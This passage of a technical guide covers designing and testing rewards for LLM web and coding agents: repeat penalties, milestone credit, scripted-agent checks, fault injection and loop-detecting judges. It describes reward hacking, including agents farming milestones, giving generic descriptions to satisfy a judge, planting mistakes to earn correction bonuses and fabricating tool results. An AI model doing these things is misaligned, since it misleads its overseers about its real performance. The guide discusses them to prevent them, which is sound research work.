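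The process reward didn't depend on the number of turns, since it compared each turn only with others at the same point. Training may have kept favouring inspection over finishing because one more careful inspection often scored better than committing to an edit.

The agent trained with the reduced weight still did much of the checking, looking at 129.8 frames per attempt, and it completed far more of its edits. Its advantage over outcome-only training came mostly from the longest task, finishing the sound and transitions, where it scored 0.293 against 0.201. The two agents were nearly equal on the other three tasks.

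These results are good evidence that a process reward can be useful early and harmful later, but they are less informative about when to reduce its weight. Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and they tested on only 81 tasks, with four attempts at each. Another project would have to plot its process and outcome rewards separately and reduce the process weight before the two diverge.

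*VAGEN* requires agents to describe what they see and predict what their next action will do. It rewards them based on a small language model's comparison of both statements with the true state. Combining this reward with a method that assigns credit turn by turn raised the average score across five kinds of task from 0.76 to 0.82. However, some agents learned to give generic descriptions that earned the reward without reflecting the particular situation. The problem was most evident with the turn-by-turn method, which was better at maximising the reward.

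The number of tool calls is also a poor measure of care. *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trained search agents to imitate long examples in which an agent revised its answer several times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, this training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's tool calls from 3.6 to 13.4 per question and its accuracy from 62.9% to 68.8%. A model half that size learned to search more but not to use what it found, and its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.1% as its calls rose from 3.0 to 9.2.

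It is safer to give checks no bonus or penalty and rely on the outcome reward than to reward checks that lead to a correction. An agent could earn a correction bonus by making a mistake on purpose and fixing it. One-time credit would limit this to one planted mistake per episode but wouldn't remove the incentive. With only the outcome reward, the agent gains from a check only if it improves the result.

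### Milder rules than a fixed penalty

He and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage uses a discount in place of a penalty. During training, the agent can submit an answer, see how closely it matches the correct one, and continue searching if the match is poor. Its correctness reward is

r × α^T

where r is the score of the answer from 0 to 1, T is the number of submissions, and α is a factor of at most 1. If α were 0.95, a correct answer would earn 0.95 on the first submission and about 0.90 on the second.

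The same idea could apply to repeats, with the outcome reward multiplied by α for each one that isn't exempt. A failed attempt already gets zero reward, so repeats can't lower it, and the agent has no reason to quit a hard task to avoid a penalty. The early retry from the delivery page would be worth 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.038, which is small but stays positive however weak the agent is.

A discount protects the final check less well. With α at 0.95, checking the address lowers the average outcome reward from 0.90 to 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.88. The check raises the average reward only if α is above about 0.97. The discount also doesn't fix the problem with GRPO groups in which every attempt succeeds, and it provides no signal against loops when every attempt fails.

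He and colleagues tested the effect of allowing only one submission during training, but not the effect of the discount itself. With one submission, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 67.3% on HotpotQA and from 78.9% to 76.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The number of tool calls fell from 7.9 to 7.4 on HotpotQA and from 8.6 to 6.2 on SimpleQA. All the agents could submit only one answer in the test, so the higher accuracy with retries in training didn't come from extra guesses. The differences are modest for sets of 512 questions, but they suggest that an agent learns something from being allowed to fail and try again.

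The method of He and colleagues gives the agent feedback on how good its answer is, which a real website won't provide. A developer who copies the method should measure performance without that feedback, as they did.

*VAGEN* uses another mild rule, penalising responses only when they are both repetitive and inaccurate. A web developer could ask the agent to state what it learned each time it rereads a page, and penalise the repeat only if the statement is wrong. An agent that rereads the order summary and reports the correct total loses nothing. But the rule works only if the statements are specific enough to check. If the agent can write "the order details look fine" every time, it can learn the same kind of generic answer that satisfied *VAGEN*'s judge.

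The mildest rule is to tell the agent that it has repeated itself and let it decide what to do next. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) introduces ToolPulse, a program that watches a coding agent and adds messages to what the agent reads. In one example, the agent ran the same search three times in a row. ToolPulse added a short reminder to the third result, and the agent went on to run the tests.

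The researchers compared no help with four kinds of message, from a brief reminder to advice written by a second language model. They tested three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks, for 1,350 attempts in all. When ToolPulse correctly flagged that an agent was persisting with an unproductive approach, the agent made a real change of approach in 61.6% to 90.9% of cases, depending on the setting. Short reminders had the highest overall rate, and longer advice was sometimes less effective.

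Agents fixed about the same share of bugs with help as without it, although some settings used less text. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that an agent can stop looping and still not solve the task. The response rates also cover only justified warnings, so they don't measure how often a mistaken warning interrupted a useful repeat.

Still, a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken penalty or a blocked call, because the agent can ignore it and the check still runs. Yang and colleagues tested ToolPulse on finished models, but a developer could also use warnings during training. The program would warn the agent after its first repeat and apply a penalty only if the agent then made the same call again with the same result and no exemption. If the agent won't receive such warnings in real use, the developer should show them less often as training goes on, so that the agent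 learns to recognise repeats by itself.

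## Testing the rules before and during training

Before training, a developer can find many faults in a reward by scoring a few scripted agents. Each script is a fixed list of actions, so the test needs no language model and takes minutes. During training, the developer can use logs and further tests to find problems missed earlier.

### Scoring scripted agents

The scripts should run in the real training environment with the real reward code. Calculating the returns by hand would miss bugs such as a milestone test that reads the wrong field or a timestamp that makes every repeated page look new.

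For the kettle task, six scripts cover the main cases. One takes the direct route. Three farm the cart milestone: one until the limit, one for 11 cycles before ordering, and one for 11 cycles with a different quantity each time. A fifth fills in the checkout form and gives up. The last is a careful agent that orders the kettle in ten steps, including reloading a page that timed out and reopening the completed form to check the address before ordering. Neither of these two extra steps triggers a milestone.

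The table uses a penalty of 0.05 for repeating a call that returns the same result. The careful agent incurs it once, for the check. Its retry is not penalized because it returned a page instead of an error.

| Scripted agent | No defence | One-time credit | Repeat penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Careful: one retry, one check | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
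| Farm until the limit | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.85 |
| Farm for 11 cycles, then order | 2.50 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| The same, with a new quantity each cycle | 2.50 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 1.40 |
| Fill in the form and give up | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Margin** | **−1.10** | **0.00** | **−1.15** | **−0.05** |

A set of rules passes if the direct and careful agents both earn higher returns than the other four agents. The margin is the lower of those two returns minus the highest return among the other four.

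None of the four sets of rules passes. The repeat penalty alone does worst, because it penalises the careful agent but not the one that varies the quantity. One-time credit alone removes the gain from farming, but two farming agents still tie with the direct route. With both rules, the agent that varies the quantity still ties with the direct route and beats the careful agent by 0.05.

GRPO would magnify that small gap. In a group with only the direct, careful and quantity-varying attempts, the careful one would get an advantage of −1.41 and the other two would get +0.71 each.

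The developer can fix the rules by exempting the check from the repeated-state penalty, reducing that penalty to 0.02, and adding a length penalty for successful attempts. The length penalty starts after step 15 and rises to 0.3 at step 30. The direct and careful agents then both score 1.40, and the next best agent, which varies the quantity, scores 1.10. Even an agent that made the purchase but wasted all 22 spare steps on the same search would score 0.66, more than the 0.40 for giving up.

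### Other tests of a reward

Researchers have used hand-picked attempts to test rewards for self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a trip that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Any sensible reward should score the parked car higher. Seven of the nine published rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score.

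The paper also calculates how likely success must be before a reward favours a risky choice over a safe one. By its rough estimates, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager.

The same calculation shows when a repeat penalty encourages quitting. Suppose the kettle agent has reached the product page and earned 0.2, under one-time credit and a penalty of 0.05. It can stop there, or it can continue and either complete the purchase for 1.40 or get stuck until the limit for −1.00. If p is its chance of success, the two choices have the same average return when

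0.2 = 1.40p − 1.00(1 − p)

This gives a threshold of p = 0.5, so an agent that would succeed 40% of the time does better by stopping. With a penalty of 0.02, the stuck attempt returns −0.28 and the threshold falls to about 29%. Without a repeat penalty, the agent loses nothing by trying.

A developer with recorded attempts can check whether the successful ones score higher than the failed ones. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) calls a reward that meets this condition "order-preserving". The test is useful but can miss reward farming. Among the scripted agents, the repeat penalty alone passes because every purchase scores at least 1.35 and no failure scores more than 0.40, yet it gives one farming agent 2.50. The two rules together fail because an agent that gives up scores higher than one that farms and then orders.

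For a large set of attempts, the developer can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures, from −1 to 1, how similarly two rewards rank the same attempts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with true ones. The score can be high despite a single serious error, so it doesn't replace the scripts.

### What to log during training

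Comparing the number of milestone events with the number of distinct milestones reveals farming, which the success rate misses if the agent still orders the kettle. The direct route triggers four events for four distinct milestones, while farming for 11 cycles triggers 15 events for the same four. The program should count events before the ledger filters out repeats, or the two numbers will always match.

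The log should also include the outcome success rate, the loop rate, the share of repeats that return new information, and the share of episodes that reach the cap. To track useful care, it should record how often the agent retries after a temporary fault and how often it checks its work before finishing. Shares can mislead without counts. In the CodeGym experiments, for example, the share of repeats that returned something new more than doubled while their number per attempt fell.

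Each time the agent repeats a call, the program should record whether the agent could still see the earlier one. Chen and colleagues sampled the agent's next action from 300 compressed histories, with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. If most repeats happen after the record is lost, the developer should improve the summaries before increasing the penalty. Better summaries may not be enough, though, because the untrained agent still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of its attempts when the summaries kept an explicit record of past actions.

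A low repeat rate doesn't show that an agent is making progress. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that chose its actions one at a time with one that planned the whole task in advance. The step-by-step agent repeated 21% of its actions, and the planning agent repeated 19%. But the planning agent took more steps overall, and its failures often came from plans that drifted from the correct route.

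The next table gives the most likely cause of each symptom and the first thing to change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change first |
|---|---|---|
| Far more milestone events than distinct milestones | Repeated credit, or a habit left over from it | One-time credit; if already in place, the repeat penalty |
| Milestone reward rises while success stalls or falls | False passes, or too large a budget | Milestone tests, then the budget |
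| Loop rate and success both fall, and episodes get shorter | Quitting to avoid penalties | Smaller penalty, minimum standard deviation |
| Loops persist on tasks where every attempt fails | No better attempt to compare with | Step-level penalty or preference pairs |
| Exact repeats fall but near-duplicates rise | Small changes that escape the signature | One-time credit and a charge for length |
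| Many penalised steps returned something new | A signature that ignores results | Compare the call and its result |
| More episodes reach the cap, with few repeats | Too low a cap | Raise the cap |
| More episodes reach the cap, with many repeats | Masking of stuck attempts | Count them as failures |
| Fewer retries after temporary faults | A penalty on useful retries | Retry exemption |
| Fewer checks and more wrong orders | A penalty on useful checks | Check exemption |
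| More checks but no more successes | A process reward for checking | Reduce its weight |

The video-editing agent showed a version of the second symptom, as its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The cause was a reward for steps that looked careful, so the table is only a starting point. The developer should read a sample of the attempts that showed the symptom before changing a rule.

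*Reward (Mis)design* suggests checking a suspected loophole by taking a recorded attempt, removing the bad behaviour with as few changes as possible, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the cart loop, the developer cuts the steps between two identical states of the shop and replays the rest. If the shorter version scores higher, the reward already favours the right behaviour and the problem is in the learning, perhaps because the agent has rarely tried the shorter route.

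### Injecting faults

A training site that never fails gives the agent no reason to retry, so the developer can't tell whether a penalty has suppressed useful retries. With fault injection, the developer makes a tool fail on purpose and records what the agent does next.

Several recent benchmarks simulate tool failures. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), tools time out, reach rate limits, refuse authorisation or change the format they accept. These faults follow a fixed plan, so a developer can test different agents on the same episode. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Gaia2 instead makes tools fail at random. Random faults are closer to ordinary use but make agents harder to compare.

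ToolMaze, another benchmark that *Same Error, Different Recovery* covers, varies whether the failure is explicit and whether it is temporary or permanent. This makes it suitable for testing repeat penalties, because a good agent retries after a temporary failure and looks for another route after a permanent one. If training reduces retries equally in both cases, the agent has learned to avoid repetition without learning when retrying helps.

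A silent failure, such as a list of results that stops too early, tests whether the agent checks its work, because it gives the agent no error message to react to. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes make up a result even when they can see an error message.

The timing of a fault matters too, because a failed action may already have changed something. *UndoBench* (2026) has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, with faults both before and after an outside system records a change. It also separates recovery from the ability to do the task. A developer can do the same by counting recoveries only on tasks that the agent completes when nothing fails.

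Four faults would cover the kettle task:

- A product page times out once. The agent should load it again.
- A product page is permanently missing. The agent should choose another suitable kettle.
- "Place order" times out after the shop has recorded the order. The agent should look at its order history before clicking again.
- The shop ignores a change of address and shows no error. The agent should reread the form and notice.

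The developer should run these faults on the same tasks before training and at regular intervals during it. If the agent retries less after the first fault, or checks less after the last two, the repeat penalty is a likely cause. If the developer trains the agent on injected faults, the final test should use different ones.

Another test starts the agent in the middle of a loop. For *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), researchers ran two models on the full WebArena benchmark and used text matching to find repeated actions. They checked by hand that the sites weren't at fault, then saved the situation at the third and sixth repetition to see what an agent would do next. A developer can keep a similar collection and test every saved version of the model on it. Each test requires only one action, so it takes far less compute than running whole episodes.

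### How well automatic judges recognise repetition

Exact matching misses loops in which the wording or the page changes slightly, so a developer may want a language model to judge repetition. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges agree with people, using 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, covering 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled each trajectory for success, for unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and for loops that made no progress towards the goal.

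The paper doesn't state how often agents repeated themselves, but the judges' results imply that the experts found a loop in 584 of the 1,106 test trajectories, or about 53%. The rate was about 37% on WebArena and 78% on WorkArena++, a set of long office tasks. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents may loop less.

The table shows how four judges performed when given the agent's actions and reasoning and a text outline of the final page. The last column is calculated from the paper's other numbers.

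| Judge | Share of its flags that were right | Share of loops it found | Share of loop-free attempts it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8% | 94.9% | about 22% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 96.9% | about 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 72.6% | about 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6% | 46.4% | about 14% |

The two strongest judges found nearly every loop but also flagged about a quarter of the attempts that had none. That is accurate enough to track a trend in a log if the judge stays the same, but too inaccurate for a penalty, which would punish many clean attempts. The judges also gave one verdict for a whole trajectory, so they didn't identify which steps to penalise. They were much worse at finding side effects. At best, about 14% of their warnings were right, so they can't be trusted to catch a duplicate order.

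More recent systems combine a simple rule with a judge. *CANDID* (2026), which helps agents operate a computer, first compares a proposed action with the last few. It treats clicks close together as the same click, so its rule deliberately flags too many actions. A language model then decides whether the agent is stuck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a guard that acts when an agent submits at least three answers in a row without doing any other work. A language model compares the answers, and the program stops the attempt only if they all mean the same thing. Combining the two is sensible because the judge sees only suspicious cases and the rule limits the damage from its mistakes.

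The judge's instructions need as much care as the rule. In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025), the instructions to the judge list retrying immediately after a failure as an example of a repetitive action, so a judge that follows them could count a sensible retry after a timeout as a loop.

### Removing one rule at a time

An ablation retrains the agent with one rule missing. To test one-time credit and the repeat penalty, the developer needs the same four versions as in the scripted test: neither rule, each rule alone, and both. Testing only the removal of each rule from the full set could mislead, because the rules depend on each other. In the image-tool experiments by Guo and colleagues, removing the penalties hurt results more on one benchmark than removing the rewards they were meant to control. To test the cap, the developer can add a fifth version with a higher one.

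Everything else should stay the same, including the starting model, the training tasks and the amount of computing. All the agents should have the same cap in the final test, whatever cap they had in training. Chen and colleagues kept their 8,000 preference pairs fixed while they changed the training method. Two alternatives to DPO had loop rates of 12.6% and 11.7%, about twice DPO's 6.1%, but success varied only from 23.8% to 25.9%. Comparing only loop rates would have made the choice of method look much more important than it was.

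On a test of 300 tasks with a success rate near 25%, two equally good agents can easily differ by up to seven percentage points by chance. Detecting a three-point difference takes at least 1,600 tasks, or a task-by-task comparison of the two agents. Training results also vary from run to run, so the developer should train each version several times if the budget allows.

Total reward can't be used to compare the versions, because each version scores the same behaviour differently. Farming for 11 cycles and then ordering earns 2.50 without any defence and 0.35 with both rules. The loop rate isn't a fair measure either, since the repeat penalty trains the agent to lower it, and an agent that quits after one step has a loop rate of zero. The final comparison needs an outcome that no milestone or penalty affects. For the kettle task, that could be whether the shop's database contains exactly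 one order, with the right kettle and address, checked on tasks the agent never saw in training.

Even an outcome check can rank the weaker agent higher. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' rules recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent gave a full sentence instead of just the park's name. On WebArena, experts put the success rate at 42.3% for GPT-4o and 33.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules put it at 25.6% for GPT-4o and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. A GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, at 52.6% compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o.

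People should review a random sample of attempts from every version, including some that the automatic check rejected. The reviewers shouldn't know which rules each agent was trained under, and they should judge the result before seeing how many steps the agent took.
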